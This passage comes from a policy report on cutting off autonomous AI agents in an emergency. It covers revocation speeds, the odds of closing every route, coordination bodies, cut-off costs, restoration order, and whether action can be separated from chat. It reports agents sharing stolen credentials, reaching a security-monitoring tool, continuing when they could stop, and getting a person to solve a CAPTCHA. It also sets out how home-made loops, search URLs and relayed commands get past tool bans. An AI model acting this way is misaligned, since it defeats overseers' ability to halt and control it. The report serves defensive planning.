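| Identity system | A signed one-hour token at a service that checks only its signature and expiry | Up to 60 minutes | Estimated |
| Identity system | Salesloft Drift, from first known theft to cancellation of its Salesforce tokens | 12 days | Measured |
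| Network | NVIDIA's Sentry isolating one agent | Milliseconds | Claimed |
| Network | A cloud provider blocking agents across many customers | No published time | |
| Counterparty | Cloudflare sending new bot-detection data across its network | A few minutes | Claimed |
| Payment cards | The 2018 ban on cryptocurrency purchases, from Bank of America's block to a ban at most large American issuers | About two days | Measured |
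| Payment cards | A card network suspending all agents' tokens | No published time | |
| Stablecoins | The Binance theft, from a researcher's warning to Tether's freeze | 23 minutes | Measured |
| Stablecoins and other crypto | The Binance theft, from its start until the fifth organisation acted | About 4 hours | Measured |

The fastest figures cover one agent or one company's network, so adding them up would badly underestimate how long a mass revocation would take. The Salesloft figure includes detection time, while the Google figure starts when somebody deletes the key.

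The closest precedent for a cut-off by many companies is the 2018 card ban, but banks could use a merchant code then and have no equivalent for agents. A few dozen large companies might cut off access in two or three days if they were willing and could already recognise the agents. Smaller firms with no list of agents and nobody on call could take weeks. Both estimates are guesses, since nobody has tried it.

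### The chance of closing every route

Speed is of little use if one route stays open. Suppose an agent has six independent routes to act, such as email, a cloud account, a code host, a browser session, a card and a crypto wallet. If each route closes with probability 0.95, the chance that all six close is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or about 74%

In a group of 10,000 such agents, about 2,650 would still have at least one way to act. Closing all six routes for 95% of agents would require each lever to work about 99.1% of the time.

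This calculation assumes that the failures have nothing to do with each other. In practice, one fault could open several routes at once. If all six companies rely on the same government list, an agent missing from the list keeps all six routes. Suppose a fault of this kind leaves every route open in 4% of cases:

| Assumption | All six routes close | All six stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 74% | About 1 in 64 million |
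| The shared fault is already part of each route's 5% failure rate | 90% | About 1 in 25 |
| The shared fault comes on top of each route's 5% failure rate | 71% | About 1 in 25 |

The second row has a better chance of a complete cut-off than the first because its failures happen together instead of being spread across many agents. But when that cut-off fails, it may fail completely. The third row is probably more realistic if the 95% comes from companies testing their own switches, because those tests would not reveal errors in the shared list.

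In the July incident, agents told each other about credentials they had found, so hundreds of agents could quickly gain access that one had discovered. On July 19, they also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that could interfere with monitoring might delay every method of cutting access that depends on an alert.

The same kinds of weakness recur elsewhere. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents and found that supposedly isolated environments had open outbound network access in 19 of them. In 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. The review covers only reported incidents, so these shares don't describe agents in general, but the recurring weaknesses are a good reason not to treat failures as independent.

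A second block on each route would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. With two independent blocks that each work 95% of the time, a route stays open in only 0.25% of cases, and all six routes close about 98.5% of the time. OpenAI concluded from the incident that controls should overlap and be independent. Blocks by a cloud provider and a card issuer would not be independent if both companies took their targets from the same list.

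### Who could pass on the order?

OpenAI had no single channel for warning everyone its agents had affected. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 28 that agents had used four accounts on four other services as part of the Hugging Face incident, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. Direct notification is manageable for four services but would not work for thousands.

Existing coordination bodies could carry part of the message:

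| Who | What they already share | Whom they can order to act | What is missing for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warnings about attacks and software flaws | CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not companies generally | A standard way to identify agents |
| The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Warnings about threats to banks and other financial firms | Nobody | Airlines, websites and most other services |
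| Card networks' fraud alerts | Lists of card numbers exposed in data breaches | Issuers usually decide which cards to block | A list of agents' payments, including those made with ordinary card numbers |
| The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers | Information about threats and weaknesses in AI models | Nobody | Banks, airlines and makers of independent harnesses |

On December 13, 2020, after hackers compromised SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA told civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products and report by noon the next day. The order named a product that agencies could look for, and a similar order could name one company's agent software.

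Card alerts are the best model for sending targets quickly because they contain identifiers that each bank's software can already read. The Frontier Model Forum would help with attribution, since its members could check whether an unexplained attack came from one of their models. Such a check in July might have linked the two investigations before the 20th if OpenAI had searched its own logs.

### What exercises have rehearsed

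The closest exercise was a set of four tabletop games run in 2025 by RAND, a research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the games' fictional cyberattack, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players acting as senior US security officials first have to respond without knowing who carried it out. A week later in the game, they learn that it was uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world.

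The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible for the attack. They favoured preparing for a wider conflict if China had launched it, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone. The players could not easily do both. They did find some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Players also asked for a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and they said the United States had no such plan and no means to carry one out. In each two-hour game, players rehearsed advising a president. The games didn't involve banks actually declining payments or email providers cancelling tokens, so they provide no evidence about how quickly revocation would spread across companies.

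Other exercises had less to do with cutting off access. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts to practise sharing information about a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. In April 2026, the US Army and companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services examined how agents could help defend against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) describes AI companies preparing for the public's reaction to a disaster.

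A few volunteer companies could run a useful rehearsal. They could give a harmless test agent accounts for email, cloud computing and payments, then send one another an order on a Sunday morning to cut it off. Each company would record when it received the order and when it first refused the agent, and the agent would keep trying to use its accounts until all of them were blocked.

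## What would a mass cut-off break, and when would it be worth the cost?

A mass cut-off would probably hurt software teams and customer service most, and do the most damage to agents' half-finished jobs. No published estimate of the total cost appears to exist. The nearest large precedent, the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, cost big American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. A cut-off can be worth ordering even when the alarm is probably false, if the possible loss is very large and the cut-off would prevent much of it.

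### Who depends on agents

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's survey results on where companies were scaling up agents, by business function. IT, knowledge management and software engineering ranked highest, each at 10% to 12% of respondents. Customer-facing service operations were at 9%, while finance, legal and risk work, and supply chains were at 5% each. The figures for particular industries are much less precise. Tinkoff and colleagues had only 52 respondents from health care and 61 from travel and logistics, so one person's answer moves the health care figure by about two percentage points.

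Software operations also give agents the most freedom. In an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The July figure was 75%, but a drop that large in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

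In most companies, people still work alongside AI. Zapier, which sells agent software, surveyed over 500 business leaders for its *AI Agents survey* (2026). The share whose companies had agents in production rose from 40% to 71% in a year, but only 30% of leaders whose companies used agents said the agents did most of their tasks without human help. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that about 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in April, and that two-thirds of users applied it only to assist with existing tasks. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it.

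Less is known about disabled users than about the other groups. Someone who cannot use a mouse, or whose screen reader fails on a badly built form, may rely on an agent to fill it in, and a chatbot that only explains which button to press can't replace that. There seems to be no count of how many people use agents this way.

Dependence may also grow in ways that adoption figures don't measure. In the McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. If that happens, fewer people will be available to take over when the agents stop.

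### Jobs that stop halfway

| Interrupted job | What it leaves behind | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving money between two payment services | The money has left the first service, but the agent never sent the second instruction | Send the second instruction or return the money |
| Correcting a hospital bill | The record stays locked, so staff cannot edit it | An administrator checks the changes and releases the lock |
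| Updating software on 100 servers | 40 servers run the new version and 60 run the old one | Finish the update or restore the old version |
| Refunding a list of customers | Some customers have their money, but the list doesn't show which | Compare the list with the payment records |

A database can avoid this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The agent's changes spread to other systems only after they pass a check. If they fail, the system reverses them. A data analysis done this way would be fairly safe to interrupt, but a flight booking would not, because the airline has to know about it before the agent can finish arranging the trip.

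The gentlest option is draining, which means refusing new tasks and giving current ones a deadline to finish. It suits cases where otherwise harmless agents have a suspected fault, but in an attack it would also give the attacker's agents time to finish. A compromise is to let each agent complete its current step but not start another, which would leave fewer locked records and half-sent payments than an immediate cut-off.

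Rolling back restores an earlier saved state, which works for files and databases the company controls. Actions in other companies' systems need compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on an older database method called a saga, which splits a long job into small steps and gives each step its own undo action. If the Lisbon agent lost access after booking the flight and the hotel, the software would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

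Some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and puts sent emails in the last group. It also warns that when several agents have worked on the same data, reversing one agent's changes may disturb another's.

A mass revocation would also stop agents from undoing what they had already done, such as booking a hotel. The *Five-Plane* design treats permission to do something as including permission to undo it. An emergency order could follow that principle by letting ordinary software or staff undo the agents' actions, using separate credentials. Those credentials would need limits, because an attacker who stole them could cancel thousands of genuine bookings.

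Few systems are ready for a mass cut-off. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 research works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. The proportion may be higher or lower among commercial products.

The remaining work goes to people, who need a list of unfinished jobs, the last confirmed step of each, and time to work through them. Suppose a company receives 4,000 customer requests a day and its staff can handle 1,000 without agents. A three-day cut-off leaves 9,000 requests waiting. If the company can clear an extra 500 a day once the agents return, the backlog will last another 18 days.

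### Two sudden losses of shared software

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Windows security software. The update was live for 78 minutes and disabled about 8.5 million computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts that at under 1% of all Windows machines. More than 97% of the disabled computers were working again by the following Thursday, according to SecurityWeek's *Incident Response*, but Microsoft expected the rest to take weeks.

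The $5.4 billion estimate comes from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, by the insurance firm Parametrix, and covers direct losses at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion* reports that health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion. It also reports that Parametrix's chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion. ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling* reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated that it might owe customers $380 million.

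The CrowdStrike outage could overstate or understate the cost of a mass revocation. CrowdStrike's update disabled the computers themselves, so staff couldn't do the work by hand. After a revocation they would still have their computers and chatbots, which should reduce the losses. But technicians in 2024 could start repairs as soon as they knew the fault, whereas a cut-off might have to last until investigators understood the threat. Many agents also run in the cloud, and Parametrix itself advises insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike case alone when they model cloud failures.

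A more recent outage, on September 3, 2026, involved agents directly. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the failure also hit Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex. OpenAI fixed its first fault in about 34 minutes, while some Grok services were down for three and a half hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that programmers who relied on a coding agent could not simply switch to an obvious rival.

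Nobody seems to have estimated what that morning cost. It was short and took away conversation as well, so it is a poor guide to a cut-off that lasts for days. But companies have had some practice with losing AI for a few hours. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites an analysis of four AI apps in the United States by Ookla, which tracks outages. Ookla counted each app's days separately and found a total of 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them.

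### Defenders would lose agents too

Hugging Face used its own agents to investigate the July intrusion. They went through more than 17,000 logged events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. AI software had also picked out the pattern of alerts that revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack code in the logs, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Its investigation could have continued even if AI developers had turned off agent features that week. A defender without such a model would have had to paste the log into a chatbot, in 85 messages of 200 events each, assuming the filters allowed it.

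Log analysis mostly involves reading, so an emergency order could exempt agents that only read security logs. People would then revoke the credentials and rebuild the machines. That would be slower than letting agents do it, but much safer if nobody yet knew which agents to trust.

Hospitals, electricity companies and payment system operators would want exemptions as well, and so would many businesses with a weaker case. Each exemption leaves working credentials for an attacker to steal. If officials exempted 2% of a million agents, 20,000 would keep their access, and an attacker might need to steal the credentials of only one. Defenders' agents are especially attractive targets because they can often see a company's whole network.

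Exempting whole industries would therefore be a mistake. A hospital may need the agent that sorts urgent test results but may manage for a week without the one that orders stationery. An exemption should name the task, come with a new credential that works only for that task, and expire within a day or so unless somebody renews it. For disabled users, the order could let an agent fill in a form as long as the person confirms each submission, by voice if necessary. Websites would then not need to ask for proof of disability.

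### A rule for deciding

Officials could compare the harm that a cut-off is likely to prevent with what it would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* the share of that loss a cut-off would avert, and *C* the cost of cutting. Without a cut-off, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Cutting is better when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

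Take *C* = $2 billion, *L* = $100 billion and *e* = 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The threshold is 2 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3%, so officials should cut if they think the threat is more likely than that to be real. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption, with *L* = $100 billion | *e* | *C* | Cut if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | $2 billion | 3.3% |
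| Many dangerous agents keep a way to act | 0.2 | $2 billion | 10% |
| Nearly all of them do | 0.02 | $2 billion | Never worth it |
| The cut costs as much as the highest CrowdStrike estimate | 0.6 | $15 billion | 25% |

Low coverage is the most serious problem. An agent that loses five of its six routes may do almost as much harm through the sixth, so *e* can be far lower than the share of routes closed. Cutting off defenders would lower *e* further.

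A low threshold also means frequent false alarms. If officials faced 20 separate alarms, each with a 5% chance of being real, and cut access every time, they would spend $40 billion. On average, one alarm would be real, and the cut-off would avert $60 billion of damage. The policy would save more than it cost, but 19 of the 20 cut-offs would look like expensive mistakes. If companies grew tired of them and complied half as well, *e* would fall to 0.3 and the threshold would rise to 6.7%, so a 5% alarm would no longer justify a cut-off.

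Officials could also freeze only agents' payments. Suppose this would cost $200 million and avert 20% of the loss. When *p* is between 1% and 4.5%, the payment freeze is a better choice than doing nothing or imposing the full cut-off. Above 4.5%, the full cut-off is better because the additional harm it averts exceeds its additional $1.8 billion cost.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody can measure *p* or *L* well for a kind of disaster that has never happened. It can still help identify which disagreements matter. With the starting numbers, officials should cut off access whether the chance is 10% or 40%, but they need to settle a dispute between 1% and 5% because the answer would change the decision. Putting a money figure on *L* also does not settle how to count deaths.

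### Who gets access back first

Each day a cut-off lasts, it does more harm and investigators learn more about the threat, so officials should reassess daily whether to continue it. Some agents can safely regain access before others. When the June 2026 export order ended, Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

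For agents, what they can do matters as much as which model they run on. A sensible order of return would be:

1. Agents that defend networks or keep critical services running, if they had no exemption.
2. Agents that only read.
3. Agents whose actions somebody can undo, with low spending caps.
4. Agents that make large payments, change account security or create other agents.

An operator should have to show who is responsible for the agent, that it doesn't contain the fault behind the emergency, and that its old credentials no longer work. Officials should also know what caused the problem before they restore the fourth group's access, because OpenAI's early restart in July let its agents back onto the internet.

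An agent restarted from a saved copy can also repeat actions or regain permissions it had already used up, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). If the Lisbon agent restarted from a copy saved just before it bought the flight, it might buy the flight again. Before restarting it, the operator should compare the agent's records with those of the airline, the hotel and the bank.

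Even a short interruption can create manual work for users. Cornelißen reports that some Codex users had to pair their phones with the service again after the September outage. A mass revocation could require millions of people to log in and grant permissions again, and criminals would probably send them fake requests to do so. Email providers and banks could reduce that risk by asking customers to reconnect agents only from inside their accounts, never through a link in a message.

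## Can autonomous action be cut off while conversation continues?

Developers can stop most autonomous action in their own chat apps and still leave people with a useful chatbot. They have much less control over customers who receive a model's text through an API, because a customer's own program can turn that text into actions. People who approve or copy a model's output are a weaker check than they seem, though they slow the model down a great deal. The best default is probably to remove tools that change something outside the conversation and keep those that only read or calculate.

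### The separation claim

Mass revocation makes sense only if removing some set of functions would end autonomous action and leave conversation useful. An action is autonomous if it has an effect outside the conversation that no person decided on. Conversation stays useful if people can still get worthwhile answers, explanations and drafts.

Most of the ChatGPT turns that Johnston and colleagues counted called no outside tool. Most of those would have worked just as well under a ban, although some probably relied on an earlier search. A ban would reduce Codex's usefulness much more, because a coding agent that can't edit files is little use for its main job.

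Revoking access would end autonomous action only if action and conversation use different channels, a person between the AI and the action is a real check, and companies can separate action from conversation in practice.

### A tool call is only text

A model writes a tool call in the same way as any other sentence. Any program that reads the model's replies can therefore act on them, even if the developer has removed the official tool calls. A simple version needs only a short loop:

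```
repeat:
    reply = the model's text, given the task and all results so far
    if the reply begins with "ACTION":
        carry out the action and add the result to the task
    otherwise:
        show the reply to the user and stop
```

OpenAI opened its text API in June 2020. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line to try to make the model work by itself, three years before OpenAI added its own format for tool calls.

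A developer can prevent this much more easily in a chat app than in an API:

| | Consumer chat app | Text API |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reply | The developer's app, which shows it to a person | The customer's program |
| Who decides whether the text triggers an action | The developer | The customer |
| What the developer can see | The conversation, and signs of automated typing | The text in both directions, but not what the program does with it |
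| How somebody could get round a cut-off | Software that types into the chat window and copies the replies | The loop above |

A developer could look for agent loops in its API traffic. An agent's requests often contain error messages or web pages from its last action, and may arrive every few seconds all night. But ordinary help-desk chatbots also send automated requests, so a detector would make mistakes.

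A limit on messages would help only a little. Suppose a busy person sends 30 messages an hour and a home-made agent needs 600. A limit of 30 an hour per account would make the agent 20 times slower, but an operator with 20 accounts could bring it back to full speed.

The developer could go further and restrict the API to approved customers that show every reply to a person. That would also stop programs that only translate or sort documents and take no action in the outside world. If the developer leaves the API open, a home-made agent still needs an email token, a working payment card and websites that accept it. Stopping agents that use a text API would therefore depend mostly on email providers, banks and websites.

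### How carefully do people check?

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

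A more revealing test used dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, which reported Anthropic's figures, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. Anthropic used the figures to justify letting software approve commands by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do this badly, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is too large to dismiss.

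The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. People seem to read a plan more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. An emergency order that relies on human approval should therefore require it rarely and for whole tasks. The employee should see one request to buy a particular flight for €310, rather than a request for each click on the airline's website.

People can also act on a chatbot's text without much thought. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes about 50 cases in which users sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Some users later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them. Such cases were very rare, and each user could have changed the message before sending it, which people can't do when an agent sends email by itself.

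### Can a chatbot talk people into acting?

A chatbot without tools could still persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

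*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. British adults chatted with a model for about seven minutes on average, and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, people whom the model had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. The effect was strongest among people who already supported the cause, so the models mainly got sympathisers to act.

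AI models can also beat professionals at persuading people to give money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while a text conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

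These experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot could get people to do something dangerous. The researchers paid people to take part, and the actions required little of them. Signing a petition is much less risky than sending a stranger money or running unknown code at work. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a decline over months would help little in an emergency that lasts a few days.

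In the opinion experiments, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, its effect on opinions fell by roughly 30%. A developer could also impose similar limits in an emergency without ending conversation, but the restricted model was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had practised against the AI. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that giving people more information made them more likely to sign, so shorter replies may do less to prevent actions than to prevent changes of opinion.

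How much persuasion matters depends on the emergency. If attackers have taken over agents through a flaw in a harness, ordinary chatbots may be safe to leave on. But if investigators suspect the model itself, or think somebody has secretly changed its instructions, the model could still influence millions of people through the chatbot.

### People who act for an AI system

A person can also carry out a model's instructions and report the results back to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system confined to a sealed computer can still affect the world through its operators. It also suggests that an uncontrolled AI could pay people or companies to complete tasks.

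*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an early example of a model asking for such help, in which an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. This happened in a safety test, and there seems to be little evidence of how often people do paid work for AI systems outside such tests.

People who relay a chatbot's commands by hand are much slower than autonomous agents. OpenAI's agents took at least 7,677 actions on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion. A person copying one command a minute for eight hours would complete 480, so matching that number in a day would take 16 people. A lone enthusiast could not keep up, but a criminal group could, and so could a company that told its staff to follow the chatbot's instructions.

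Freezing agents' payments would make it harder for an agent to hire strangers, though it wouldn't affect people who help without pay. When people relay a model's commands, it is easier to hold somebody responsible, because a named person with an employer carried out each action. But a person who pastes commands without reading them provides no check, even though the model can only show text to a person.

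### Where would the line fall?

An order could remove all tools, or it could block only "write" actions, which change something outside the conversation. A narrower order could block only unsupervised actions, meaning write actions that no person approved beforehand. The table shows how each version would apply to some hard cases.

| Case | Why it is hard | All tools removed | Write actions removed | Unsupervised actions removed |
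|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search that only reads | A request can carry data out | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Code run in a sealed sandbox | The seal may leak | Stops | Continues if tests show no leak | Continues if tests show no leak |
| Drafting an email | The user may send it unread | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Memory across sessions | Notes can carry a task from one chat to the next | Stops | Old notes stay, but the model adds no new ones | Continues if the user approves new notes |
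| Chatbot that issues refunds | Conversation and payment happen in one product | Answers questions only | Answers questions and looks up orders | Refunds wait for staff approval |
| Voice assistant | The user's spoken request may itself be the approval | Talks only | Reads out the weather, but can't unlock a door | Carries out specific spoken commands |
| Coding assistant with approval at each step | Users approve almost everything | Suggests code from pasted text | Reads files and suggests changes | Edits files after approval |

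An agent can do harm through search. It could put a stolen password into a web address it requests, which would send the password to whoever runs the site. On some websites, opening a link can also trigger an action, such as confirming a booking. A developer could reduce both risks by letting the model search only a stored copy of the web.

Memory matters because a model that keeps notes can continue a long task from one conversation to the next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would keep nothing between questions, partly to hinder strategies that need many steps. In an emergency, letting a chatbot read old notes but not add new ones would be a reasonable compromise. Users could still paste in text from an earlier conversation.

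Supervision depends on who approves the action. With the refund chatbot, the customer is a person in the loop but has every reason to approve their own refund, so approval has to come from someone with authority over the company's money.

### The debate over tool AI

The question of whether AI can be useful without acting predates today's agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that the institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

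Karnofsky divided an AI's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Since most software keeps the two steps separate, programmers can replace "execute" with "summarize". People would still benefit from the AI's intelligence and could inspect its reasoning before anything happened. Karnofsky would also let a tool use a fixed set of safe look-ups, much as a ban on write actions would.

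The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents on both speed and intelligence. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. An AI that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a problem, should also learn and reason better than one that can't. And an agent can do everything a tool does, because it can choose not to act when acting wouldn't help.

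Gwern also doubted that people would remain a useful check. By about 2007, wins in chess games between teams of people and programs increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if somebody asks a tool for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern argued it would, since tens of millions of people now use agents. But Gwern's argument about speed concerns what people choose when they compete over years. A three-day cut-off covering every company would slow them all, so none would fall much behind a rival. The argument is a better reason to expect pressure to end a cut-off early, especially if foreign companies or users of open-weight models could keep their agents.

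Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether advanced AI had to be one powerful agent and described it as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, with agents as one kind of product. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's 2026 update, explains how people could organise such services. Competing models draft plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets. A system with a small job and a deadline has little use for extra money or power, so people could get very capable AI without giving any system an open-ended goal.

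This is the best argument for an order that spares supervised work. But an airline can't see whether a booking request belongs to a limited task or an open-ended one. Drexler also warned that competition might favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", so good organisation may not solve the problem of persuasion.

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal would change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that today's models may pick up hidden goals because they learn to imitate people and are rewarded for answers people like. Developers would train a Scientist AI to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Ordinary code that people can inspect would propose any actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), that code proposes installing a software patch, the Scientist AI predicts the consequences,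 and a separate layer checks them against safety limits before allowing the installation.

Even without tools, a chatbot with hidden goals could still steer its users. This proposal could address that danger, because a predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to steer them. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, if several assumptions hold. They specify what the system must do but haven't finished designing it, and their proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

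Text would not be harmless even if it came from a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn such a system into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the results of each action. The same loop gets around a ban on tool calls.

### Three versions of the cut

| What the order removes | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
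| All tools | Official tool calls, including searches and code runs | Answers from training data and pasted text, and home-made loops | Low for developers, who can use one switch per product |
| Write actions | Sending, buying, posting, editing and deleting through official tools | Search, analysis and drafting, along with leaks through look-ups | Medium, because somebody has to sort the tools |
| Unsupervised actions | Scheduled runs and changes that nobody approved | Anything a person approves, carefully or not | High, because services need proof that a person gave the approval |

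Removing all tools is quickest, but it also blocks harmless searches. It suits the first hours of an emergency, or an emergency where investigators think a model is leaking data through look-ups.

Removing only write actions would keep much more of what people use chatbots for. The main drawback is the time needed to sort the tools. At one minute per tool, 100 reviewers would need almost 30 hours to sort the 177,436 public tools in Stein's study. Developers could act sooner by blocking every tool except a short list they had already checked, such as their own search and file-reading tools.

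Blocking only unsupervised actions would cause the least disruption but give the weakest protection, because users approve so many actions without checking them. It would suit a long cut-off better than a sudden one, because businesses could resume some work, and banks and software companies would have time to set up approvals that an agent cannot give itself.
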